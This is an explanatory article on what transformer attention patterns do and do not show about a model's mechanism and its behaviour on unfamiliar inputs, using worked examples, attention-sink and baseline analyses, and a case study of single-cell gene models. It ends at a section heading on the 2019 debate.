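# Attention patterns as evidence about how a model works and how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs

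## What an attention pattern is and what is claimed from it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to assign a probability to every possible next token. Attention is the operation that moves information between token positions. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, and for each text, each head computes a matrix of weights called the head's attention pattern. Row *i* of the matrix gives the weight, as a share of the total, that the head puts on each token when it updates token *i*'s vector.

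Attention patterns appeal to researchers because they are easier to read than almost anything else inside a network. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe early visualisation studies in which heads linked verbs to their direct objects ("baked" to "cake") and pronouns to the people they stood for ("her" to "lawyer"). It is easy to go on to claim that such a head does a grammatical job in the model, and then that a model with such a head will get the grammar right in sentences unlike those it learned from. But whether a pattern causes a behaviour and whether it predicts that behaviour are separate questions that need different evidence and can have different answers.

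### One head, step by step

The model keeps a running vector at every position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the vector for the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. A head then does the following.

1. It multiplies each $x_i$ by three matrices, which training has fixed, to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$.
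2. It scores each pair of positions by the dot product of query and key, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query. A model that writes from left to right computes scores only for $j \le i$, so that no token can draw on later ones.
3. It turns each row of scores into weights with the softmax function, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$. These weights are the attention pattern.
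4. It averages the value vectors with those weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
5. It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream: $x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O r_i$.

The standard formula includes a division by $\sqrt{d}$, which Elhage and colleagues leave out. Without it, the scores grow with the size of the vectors and the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token, which makes training difficult.

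Given the text "The dogs often", a model must predict either "bark" or "barks" as the next word. An invented head, 5.3 (the third head in the fifth layer), updates the last position, "often". To keep the sums short, its queries and keys have four entries, its values have two, and the residual stream has three. Heads in real models more often use 64 or 128 entries. The query at "often" is (2, 0, 1, 0), and the other numbers are as follows.

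| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| dogs | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (3, 0) |
| often | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |

The score is the dot product divided by $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The exponentials of the three scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted average of the values is

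0.090 × (0, 1) + 0.665 × (3, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) = (1.995, 0.580).

Suppose the output matrix turns any pair (a, b) into (a, b, −a). The head then adds (1.995, 0.580, −1.995) to the residual stream at "often". If the stream held (0.5, 1, 0.2) before, it now holds (2.495, 1.580, −1.795). If later layers convert the first entry into probability for plural verbs and the last entry into probability for singular ones, head 5.3 has pushed the model towards "bark".

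The three weights form only the last row of the pattern. The first row is (1, 0, 0) whatever the text, because the first token can attend only to itself. Since every row sums to one, each weight is a share of the total. If a different first word had a key that scored higher, the weight on "dogs" would fall even if the score for "dogs" stayed the same.

### Where a head draws from, and what it copies

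If the value of "dogs" changes from (3, 0) to (−3, 0) and every query and key stays the same, the attention pattern does not change. But the head now adds (−1.995, 0.580, 1.995), which pushes the model towards "barks".

Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads in general as having two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and what it writes at the destination. An attention map shows only the first part. A reader who sees a heavy weight on "dogs" can tell that whatever the head copied came mostly from that position, provided the values are of similar size, but not whether the copied information favours the plural verb, works against it or doesn't affect it.

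The vector at the "dogs" position also contains more than the word itself. An attention map labels each position with its token, but a head in layer 5 operates on residual-stream vectors to which four earlier layers have already added their output. In the example, after head 5.3 has run, the position of "often" contains a plural marking that came from "dogs". A head in layer 6 that put all its weight on "often" would pick up that marking, but its map would make it look as if the head had something to do with adverbs.

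Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, an early transformer in which tokens draw on words to both sides. They calculated how strongly a small change in each input token would alter the vector at a given position. The position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total effect after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger effect than the position's own token in 30% of cases. These percentages come from one old model and one way of measuring, so they can't be assumed to hold for current models, but the mixing itself is general. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer language model maps different texts to different internal representations, except in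 cases with probability zero. The main results concern only the vector at the last position, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes in its summary of the proof, so that vector is enough, in principle, to identify the whole text before it.

The labels are still useful. Brunner and colleagues could recover the original token from 93% of BERT's last-layer vectors, using a linear map and a search for the nearest match. In a left-to-right model, the vector at position *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t*, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out, so the vector at "dogs" can hold information about "The" and "dogs" but not about "often". "Attends to 'dogs'" is acceptable shorthand as long as one remembers that it refers to the position where "dogs" stood, including everything that earlier layers have added there.

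### Terms for testing a claim

In-distribution (ID) inputs resemble the model's training data, or the data on which someone made a finding. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from it systematically. The choice of reference data matters because an ordinary English sentence can closely resemble a model's training data but differ from the two hundred template sentences on which a researcher studied a head. In a typical example from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the task is to decide whether an item's price falls between two bounds, and an OOD version swaps the dollar sign for a lira sign. The correct answers stay the same, but changes of this kind lower the model's accuracy. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead train models on strings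 of brackets that two rules label identically. One rule counts brackets, and the other checks that they nest properly. Because the rules agree on every ID string, ID accuracy can't show which rule a model has learned. The OOD set therefore contains only strings that the two rules label differently.

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component and measuring how the output changes. A researcher can set a head's output to zero, replace it with an average, or flatten its pattern so that every available token gets equal weight. In the example, weights of one third each would give an average value of (1, 1) instead of (1.995, 0.580), roughly halving the push towards the plural verb.

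AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two kinds of case, such as a model's right and wrong answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two right answers (the positive cases) score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the score ranks the cases, so a score can have a high AUROC even if its values are useless as probabilities.

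A faithful explanation describes the process by which the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with a plausible explanation, which people find convincing. They argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they call for assessing degrees of faithfulness instead of classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful. Plausibility is especially easy to mistake for faithfulness in attention maps. For example, a map in which the verb position attends to the subject looks right to anyone who knows grammar, even if it does not describe how the model produced its output.

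### Four claims about one head

Suppose researchers examine head 5.3 on several hundred short sentences in which the subject is the only noun, such as "The dogs often bark" and "My sister never sings". They might then claim any of the following.

- Description: at the word before the verb, the head attends to the subject.
- Causal effect: flattening the head's pattern makes the model less likely to choose the correct verb form in these sentences.
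- Mechanism: the head performs one step of the model's method for agreement, namely finding the subject and copying its number (singular or plural) to the place where the model chooses the verb.
- Prediction: because the head attends to the subject in these sentences, the model will also choose correctly after "The keys to the cabinet", where a second noun stands between the subject and the verb.

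The description requires only a count of weights, but its wording can still imply more than the data support. In these sentences the subject is the only noun, and therefore the most recent one, so "attends to the most recent noun" would describe the same weights equally well.

To show that the head has a causal effect, researchers need to intervene on it, and their result applies to the sentences, type of intervention and performance measure they used. The result doesn't show what the head contributes. To claim a mechanism, they would have to show what information the head copies, which later components use that information, and that agreement does not reach the output mainly by some other route. Researchers investigate these questions by studying circuits (subsets of a model's components that together carry out a task) and by using activation patching, which swaps internal values between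 inputs. Unlike these claims, the prediction is about the whole model's output on sentences that nobody has yet run, and the head is only evidence for it.

A description of an attention pattern is most easily mistaken for an account of mechanism when it says that a head "performs" something. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level causal hierarchy: association (do A and B go together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (would B have been different in this case if A had been different?). Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Their list of recurring overstatements includes inspecting attention weights and concluding that a "head performs X", which jumps two levels, from association to counterfactual. In their pilot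 survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

That proportion is uncertain. Language models did the annotating, with only moderate agreement on how strongly each claim was worded, and when the main annotator model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the rate of overstatement it found fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the figure as proof that the underlying findings are wrong. It does support the more modest conclusion that a reader cannot infer the type of evidence from the verb in the abstract.

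### Why mechanism and prediction come apart

The mechanistic claim about head 5.3 can be true of the short sentences and still lead to a wrong prediction about other sentences. Suppose that on the short sentences the head finds the subject and copies its number, and the model relies on this. The head might find the subject by responding to subjects or by responding to the nearest preceding noun. On the short sentences, both rules produce the same pattern, the same output and the same result under every ablation. But after "The keys to the cabinet", a head that follows the nearest noun copies the singular from "cabinet" instead of the plural from "keys". Li and colleagues found a change of this sort when they moved from ID to OOD bracket strings. A quarter of the heads of one common type favoured the opposite tokens from those their ID behaviour implied.

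A complete account of the mechanism would be enough to predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs, since anyone who knew exactly how the head computes its scores could work out where it attends in any sentence. But that account would have to cover the head's arithmetic on all inputs, along with that of every other component that might take over from it or override it. In practice, researchers establish a simplified description that fits the data they tested it on. The description may well extend to new data, but that is a further claim and needs its own test.

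An attention pattern can also predict a behaviour without causing it, if the two share a cause. Suppose a hundred models differ only in the random numbers their training started from. Some learn to represent sentence structure, and those models both form a head like 5.3 and handle "The keys to the cabinet" correctly. Across the hundred models, the pattern on short sentences predicts the behaviour on long ones, so a researcher could use it to pick out the reliable models. But other components may be choosing the verb, and the head may be a by-product of the same learned structure. As Joshi and colleagues note, a correlation between A and B fits a common cause of both just as well as it fits A causing B. The by-product can even work against the behaviour it predicts. Li and colleagues found that ablating some of their predictive heads improved the models' performance on the rule those heads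 predicted.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more extreme, fictional case in which a system explains each answer by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better as a result. The highlights predict correctness very well but have no connection with how the system reached its answer.

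An ablation without effect therefore does not refute a predictive claim, nor does a failed forecast on new inputs refute a mechanism established on the old ones. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust a forecast that has no mechanism behind it. Li and colleagues defend such forecasts by comparing them to work in genetics, where researchers learned something useful by linking red hair to how people respond to painkillers without first tracing the pathway. Joshi and colleagues reply, in effect, that success on one set of inputs justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. If forecasts can be checked against many new cases and mistakes do little harm, a track record can substitute for a mechanism. But there will be no track record when the inputs that matter are rare or dangerous, and an unexplained correlation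 could break without warning.

### An evidence ladder, and what it leaves out

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ranks claims about a head on five ascending levels: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Huang lists these levels in a single line, but they can be illustrated with head 5.3.

| Rung | What it would mean for head 5.3 |
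|---|---|
| Correlation | The more weight the head puts on the subject, the more often the model chooses the right verb form. |
| Decodability | A simple classifier can tell from the head's output whether the subject is plural. The model need not use that information. |
| Intervention effect | Ablating the head makes the right verb form less likely. |
| Specific causal contribution | Ablating the head harms agreement more than it harms unrelated tasks. |
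| Mechanistic role | Further experiments show which computation the head carries out and how the rest of the model uses it. |

The two lowest rungs are both associational in Pearl's terms. A description of the attention pattern alone falls below both, because it relates the attention weights only to the input, not to anything the model does.

Huang's own experiment shows how hard the upper rungs are to reach. It tested GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, on repeating the last word of a four-word sequence when the sequence appeared a second time. Huang picked the five heads whose ablation did the most damage on one half of the examples, then measured them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for heads drawn at random and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random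 draws matched the chosen five, which is good evidence for an intervention effect. The next rung required ablation to do more damage on copying than on an unrelated arithmetic task, by a wider margin than for random heads. The first run gave a p-value of 0.078, and a larger rerun gave 0.274. Huang therefore claims only the third rung, and states that the result does not show that the heads "compute induction" (induction is the name for this sort of copying).

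The rungs of this ladder order claims about a head's part in producing the output on a given set of data, from weakest to strongest. Whether a claim carries over to other data is a separate question at every rung, so it would be a mistake to add prediction under a shift of inputs at the top. An ablation effect or a well-supported mechanistic role may vanish on new inputs, while a plain correlation from the bottom rung may persist and predict the model's behaviour. Testing on held-out examples does not settle whether a claim carries over. Huang's held-out sequences guard against a lucky choice of heads, but they are still in-distribution because they came from the same generator as the sequences used to choose the heads.

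## Measuring a pattern and comparing it with simple baselines

The description of head 5.3, "at the word before the verb, the head attends to the subject", doesn't specify how much weight counts as attending or in how many sentences the head has to do it. Once a researcher sets both thresholds, the description becomes a detector, which is a rule that other people can run on other heads, models and texts, and that can give a negative result.

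### From a heatmap to a detector

A detector needs a score for each input. For head 5.3, this could be the attention weight from the word before the verb to the subject. The researcher then sets the minimum score for a sentence to count and the minimum share of sentences that must count for the head to qualify. Here are invented scores for heads 5.3 and 2.1 on the same ten sentences, with each head's scores sorted from high to low.

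| Head | Weight on the subject | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 0.71, 0.69, 0.67, 0.66, 0.62, 0.61, 0.58, 0.55, 0.34, 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 2.1 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.21, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.52 |

The two heads put similar average weight on the subject, but the weight varies much more across sentences for head 2.1. Head 5.3 gives the subject a moderate weight in almost every sentence, while head 2.1 gives it either nearly all of its attention or very little. The share of sentences counted as attending to the subject depends on the threshold.

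| Threshold | Head 5.3 | Head 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% |

Only head 5.3 qualifies with a threshold of 0.5 and a required share of 80%, while only head 2.1 qualifies with a threshold of 0.8 and a required share of 50%. A researcher who reports a single pair of cut-offs is therefore choosing which head to write about, perhaps without noticing. It is better to sweep both cut-offs over a grid and report all the results. The sweep also shows that head 2.1's share stays at 50% whatever the threshold. The sentences therefore probably fall into two kinds, and the researcher should find out what separates them.

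A single heatmap can hide how much a head's attention varies between sentences. The clearest one in these data shows head 2.1 putting 95% of its weight on the subject, but the head mostly ignores the subject in half the sentences. The risk of choosing a misleading example grows with the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 144, and over several hundred sentences one of them will produce a map that seems to fit almost any rule. Choosing heads on one half of the data and scoring them on the other, as Huang did for ablations, removes the advantage of a lucky pick. Authors can also select their example maps at random. Ten sentences are too few to estimate how often a head passes. If it passes on 8 of 10, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, whereas 800 of 1,000 would narrow the range to between 77% and 82%.

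Another weakness of the raw weight as a score is that its meaning changes with the length of the text. A head that spreads its weight evenly gives each of three tokens 0.33 and each of thirty tokens 0.033. Researchers can divide the weight by this even share, or check only whether the right tokens get more weight than the others. Li and colleagues use the second method for their bracket models. A head passes on a string if some threshold, which may differ from string to string, separates the two classes of token, and it must pass on at least 80% of the strings that contain both classes. Strings with only one class are excluded because they would pass automatically. The weakness of ranking is that it ignores the size of the difference, so a head that gives one class 0.051 and the other 0.049 passes just as one that gives 0.5 and 0.01 does.

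### Large weights on short vectors

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, so a token with a large weight still adds little if its value vector is very short. For example, if a head attends to three tokens with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths (norms) of 0.1, 2 and 1, then the weighted vectors have lengths of 0.07, 0.4 and 0.1. The first token has the largest weight but adds the shortest vector.

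| Token | Weight | Value norm | Weight × norm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 12% |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 70% |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 18% |

On an attention map, token A dominates. In what the head actually writes, most of the length comes from B.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring $\lVert A_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$, the length of each token's value vector after it is multiplied by the output matrix and the attention weight. The measure has to include the output matrix because that matrix can stretch some values and shrink others. For head 5.3 in "The dogs often", the output matrix turns the values into vectors of length 1, 4.24 and 2. Multiplying these lengths by the attention weights gives 0.09, 2.82 and 0.49, which raises the share of "dogs" from 67% to 83%. This strengthens the original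 reading, but in other cases the correction can overturn the reading from the weights alone.

Attention weights alone can overstate how much a token contributes to a head's output. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the special marker that separates two passages, yet changing the weights on the marker hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences through BERT and found that these tokens contributed little once they took into account the length of the vector that each weight multiplies. Larger weights tended to fall on shorter vectors, so the two partly cancelled. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, a difference that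 the attention weights did not reflect.

The same group tested the correction on a task with known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to identify which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest raw weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8% against human annotations, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. A dedicated alignment program, fast_align, scored 28.4%. Both attention results used the row for the step at which the model reads the English word, and this choice of row mattered more than the correction. When the researchers used the row for the step at which the model writes the word, one position earlier, the best error rates were 47.7% with raw weights and 41.4% with vector lengths.

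Multiplying by the norm still leaves out direction. If B and C in the example pointed in exactly opposite directions, they would partly cancel and together add 0.30 instead of 0.50. A long vector may also carry information that no later component uses. The corrected figure describes what a head writes more accurately, but it can't replace an intervention.

### Attention sinks

The weights in each row must sum to one, so a head always has to attend to something. When a text contains nothing for a head to pick up, the head can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is short, so that its output is close to zero. A token that attracts weight this way is called an attention sink. BERT's separator marker is one example, and in left-to-right language models the usual sink is the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used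 models the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

An attention sink can easily cause a false positive in the detector for head 5.3. In "Dogs often bark", the subject is the first token, so a head that puts its attention there regardless of grammar scores perfectly. The test sentences need subjects in several positions, and the researcher needs to know which heads use the first token as a sink.

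The usual measure, as *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) sets it out, averages the weight that position *k* receives from itself and every later position in a text of *T* tokens:

$$\bar\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}$$

A head counts as sinking at position *k* if this average exceeds a threshold, and the measure for the whole model is the share of its heads that sink there. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.3 when it adapts the measure to Mamba, a non-transformer architecture from which researchers can derive a similar matrix.

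A large attention weight isn't enough to identify a sink, however, because the first word of a text is sometimes important. The survey therefore defines a sink as a token that receives a large weight but carries little information. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests looking for tokens with a high weight and a low value norm, which also finds sinks in other places, such as on punctuation. Some newer models have a learned sink parameter that takes a share of the attention but isn't a token. In one of them, DeepSeek-V4, the first token still attracts a substantial share, so a measurement has to add the two shares together.

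Sinks are harder to filter out in a model that is still learning. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared saved copies of the Pythia language models from just before and just after they acquired an ability such as repeating a string. For each head, they inserted the later attention pattern into the earlier copy and measured how much more probable the right answer became. Many of the top-ranked heads turned out to be sinks. The researchers dropped a head if its weight on the first token rose at *every* position between the two copies. The more obvious filter, which drops a head if every position puts its largest weight on the first token, had missed heads that were still becoming sinks. Under the filter they used, a head that had learned to attend elsewhere from even one position could stay, as long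 as its weight on the first token did not rise there.

This filter is strict: it would discard a head that moved most of its weight onto a useful token if the head also gave slightly more weight to the first token at every position. The filter also needs two copies of the model, so classifying heads in a single finished model requires using the average weight and the value norm instead.

Excluding sinks also changes the chance baseline. Baherwani and colleagues took the 16 most influential heads for each of several strings and measured the overlap between sets as the number of heads two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. For Pythia's 410-million-parameter model, the average overlap was 0.229, against 0.048 for sets drawn at random from the heads that were not sinks. A baseline of 0.048 corresponds to roughly 175 eligible heads out of the model's 384. Drawing from all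 384 would have lowered the baseline to about 0.021, making the measured overlap about eleven times the baseline instead of about five.

A head that puts most of its attention on a sink, such as the first token, may still use the rest to do something. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights shows how the head divides that rest. If the first token took 0.9, a weight of 0.08 on the subject becomes 0.8. The head still reads little from the subject, though, unless the subject's value vector is large. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) checked how heads use their remaining attention in models that take in images as well as text. A head that gave 80% of its image attention to sinks could in principle have put the rest on the object in question, giving it 50 times the share it would get if attention were spread evenly. Such heads in fact gave the object about a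 tenth of that even share. Heads that gave sinks less than half of their image attention gave the object 10 to 30 times the even share.

The same paper reports a threshold sweep for a rule that flags sink tokens by a similarity score instead of by their attention weight. In models with full attention, the rule caught every sink at all thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, so the exact choice hardly mattered. In the Gemma-4 model, fewer than half of the flagged tokens were sinks at every threshold, and above 0.7 the rule began to miss real sinks. Every detector needs a sweep like this, repeated for each new model, because a threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

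### Baselines

A head can pass a well-made detector, with values and sinks accounted for, without showing anything the model learned. The quickest check is to run the same detector on a copy of the model with random weights, or with its trained weights shuffled. Any pattern the detector finds there must come from the architecture and the texts. Masking alone can produce a pattern, because more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones. In a left-to-right head that spreads its weight evenly, the first token receives all the weight from itself, half from the second token, a third from the third, and so on. In a text of nine tokens this averages 0.31, so at a threshold of 0.3 a head with no preference would count as a first-token sink. In a text of 100 tokens the average drops to 0.05.

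A head can also score well because of simple regularities in the inputs. In "The dogs often bark" and "My sister never sings", the subject is the second token and comes just before the adverb, so a head that attends to the previous token would get a perfect score for finding subjects. Before calling head 5.3 a subject head, the researcher should score a few simple rules, such as choosing the second token, the previous token or the most frequent noun, on the same sentences, and then add sentences on which those rules fail. In "The two dogs next door often bark", for example, the subject is neither the second token nor the one just before the adverb.

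To test a claim that a pattern predicts something, a researcher has to compare it with a predictor that lacks the pattern. The researcher fits one model to easily obtained information alone and another to the same information plus the pattern, then compares them on held-out cases. The difference in performance is the pattern's incremental value. A pattern can predict well by itself and have no incremental value if the easily obtained information already contains everything useful in it. Li and colleagues needed this comparison because the number of layers in a bracket model already helps predict which rule it will follow, as none of their one-layer models learned nesting. They report that attention patterns improved the prediction beyond what the training settings gave.

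### Gene regulation in single-cell models

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used these comparisons to test a widely used interpretation of attention in single-cell models, and it failed. These models are transformers that treat a cell as a text and its genes as tokens, and they are trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells. Under this interpretation, if one gene's token attends strongly to another's, one of the genes probably regulates the other. The papers that introduced two of these models, Geneformer and scGPT, present discovering gene networks from attention as a key application.

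Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's attention in cells from the human K562 line with TRRUST, a curated database of which genes regulate which. Attention at layer 15 separated known regulatory pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.649 for the correlation between two genes' activity, which requires no neural network. The layers also differed in a way that makes biological sense. Pairs of proteins that physically interact stood out most at the earliest layer, and regulatory pairs stood out most in the later ones.

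Some of attention's success at predicting known regulatory links reflected how many targets each regulator had. A few regulators have many known targets, so a score can do well by ranking those regulators highly, even if it doesn't distinguish their targets from other genes. In an analysis of layer 13, Kendiukhov shuffled the known links while keeping the number of links each gene had. Attention had an AUROC of about 0.66 on the real links and 0.63 on the shuffled ones.

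The choice of measure could reverse a conclusion. For scGPT, Kendiukhov kept each gene's 100 strongest links and checked them against the known links in TRRUST. Increasing the number of cells from 200 to 1,000 made the result worse in all nine runs. AUROC, which uses the full ranking, rose from 0.86 to 0.93 with the same increase. Only 51 of about 3.7 million candidate pairs were known links, so even a good ranking could leave almost none of them above the cut-off.

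#### Predicting what happens when a gene is silenced

If attention reflects regulation, it should help predict which genes change when researchers silence a given one. A published experiment had used CRISPR interference to silence chosen genes in K562 cells. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by attention and measured how well the ranking picked out those that changed. Attention in layer 13, which he had chosen in advance using brain cells, gave an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for correlation.

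Three statistics about single genes did much better: how much a gene's activity varies between cells, its average activity, and the share of cells in which the measurement misses it. They reached 0.81 to 0.88 on the 151 silenced genes used for this comparison. These statistics don't depend on which gene the researchers silenced, so ranking the candidates by variance gives the same order every time. That ranking still beat the ones from Geneformer's attention, which were specific to each silenced gene. Genes whose activity varies a lot are more likely to change after any disturbance.

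Kendiukhov tested whether attention adds information that the single-gene statistics lack, using 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and a candidate gene. The split between training and test data kept all pairs with the same silenced gene together. A logistic regression on the single-gene statistics reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention changed the AUROC by −0.0004, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0. Holding out candidate genes as well, or replacing the regression with decision trees, made no real difference. The largest gain in any version was 0.009, a relative improvement of less than 4%, on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

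In a further test, Kendiukhov matched each gene that changed with five unchanged genes that had similar statistics. Attention alone still scored 0.609, so some signal remained, but attention again added nothing to the single-gene model.

Kobayashi and colleagues' value correction, which measures how much one token contributes to another, would be natural to try on this task but remains untested. Kendiukhov tried a related idea, comparing the blended vectors that two genes receive from all the others. Its best layer scored 0.587, against 0.787 for raw attention at its best.

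#### Removing the "regulatory" heads

A head that predicts poorly may still affect what the model does, so Kendiukhov also intervened on the model. He ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each recovered TRRUST. The best five scored between 0.70 and 0.75, against an average of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The top five of 324 draws from a bell curve would score about that high, so these heads look like the upper end of a continuous range rather than a separate class.

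Removing the top 50 heads lowered the AUROC for silenced genes from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a statistically significant drop. Replacing the attention patterns of the top 5 or 10 heads with equal weights barely changed the AUROC.

Removing the heads that best match known regulation did no detectable harm on this measure. Kendiukhov concludes that these "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones, but the full set of results doesn't support that stronger claim. Removing 10 random heads did harm, and removing 20 did more, but removing 50 had no significant effect. If random heads were generally more important, removing 50 should have done the most damage. The drop at 20 probably reflects which heads were in that draw.

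An ablation can also have no measured effect because it hardly changed the model. To check for this, Kendiukhov measured how much six interventions changed the model's internal vectors and outputs. Three of them flattened attention patterns, and the other three switched off feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately). All six changed the internal vectors. Flattening the top ten heads changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as flattening ten random ones. So these heads do affect what Geneformer computes, even though the effect doesn't appear in the AUROC for silenced genes.

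One group of null results deserves less weight. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14, or the feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 15, left the AUROC at exactly 0.704, the same as the score computed from layer 13's attention. If Kendiukhov used that layer's attention here too, removing components that come after it could not have changed the score, so the lack of change is not evidence about whether those components matter.

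#### Other cells

How attention compared with correlation depended on the experiment. When researchers activated genes in K562 cells instead of silencing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation scored 0.65 over 77 genes. In the silencing data, layer 15 had beaten correlation by 0.04, even after a correction for having searched 18 layers, but in the activation data correlation did better than layer 15. The samples of T cells and neurons covered only seven genes each, too few to support a conclusion.

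In RPE1 cells, which come from the human retina, attention clearly outperformed correlation but still did worse than the single-gene statistics. Adding attention to those statistics again made practically no difference.

| AUROC for genes that change after silencing | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Share of cells in which the gene is missed | 0.81 | 0.80 |
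| Average activity | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Variance | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All three single-gene statistics together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In RPE1 cells, attention beat correlation across more than a thousand silenced genes, with a very small p-value, so a paper that compared attention only with correlation could have reported a success. Kendiukhov attributes this result to attention being a better stand-in than correlation for the single-gene statistics in these cells. The result also depended on the choice of candidate genes. For the 418 silenced genes that were themselves among the 2,000 most variable, attention scored 0.699 and correlation 0.723 when the candidates included all 3,309 genes. When only the 2,000 most variable genes were candidates, attention scored 0.762 and correlation 0.593.

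The title's claim that attention captures co-expression also needs some qualification. When Kendiukhov controlled for how strongly the two genes in a pair were correlated, 97% of attention's association with TRRUST remained. When he instead removed what the single-gene statistics could explain, about three quarters of attention's above-chance signal disappeared. Attention therefore contains information about regulation beyond co-expression, but that information did not improve predictions of what silencing a gene would do.

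Silencing a gene also has indirect effects, so a method that fails to predict the overall result could still identify the gene's direct targets. The study also had no positive control, a case with known causal links that the method should recover, and Kendiukhov points out that no accepted one exists at this scale. He limits the result to the components he tested. A model may predict well even if its attention is a poor guide to how it does so, and the regulatory information could be elsewhere, for instance in the residual stream. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) broke down the residual streams of both Geneformer and scGPT into thousands of simpler features. Many of these features matched known biological pathways, but few responded in a way that was specific to the gene perturbed.

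## Why different patterns can produce the same output

Kendiukhov compared attention with simpler predictors of the same outcome. An older criticism concerns the link between an attention pattern and the model's own output. If a very different pattern would have produced the same answer, it is unclear in what sense the observed pattern explains it. Three papers from 2019 tested this on text classifiers. Their conclusions look contradictory largely because the papers addressed different questions.

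### The dispute of 2019

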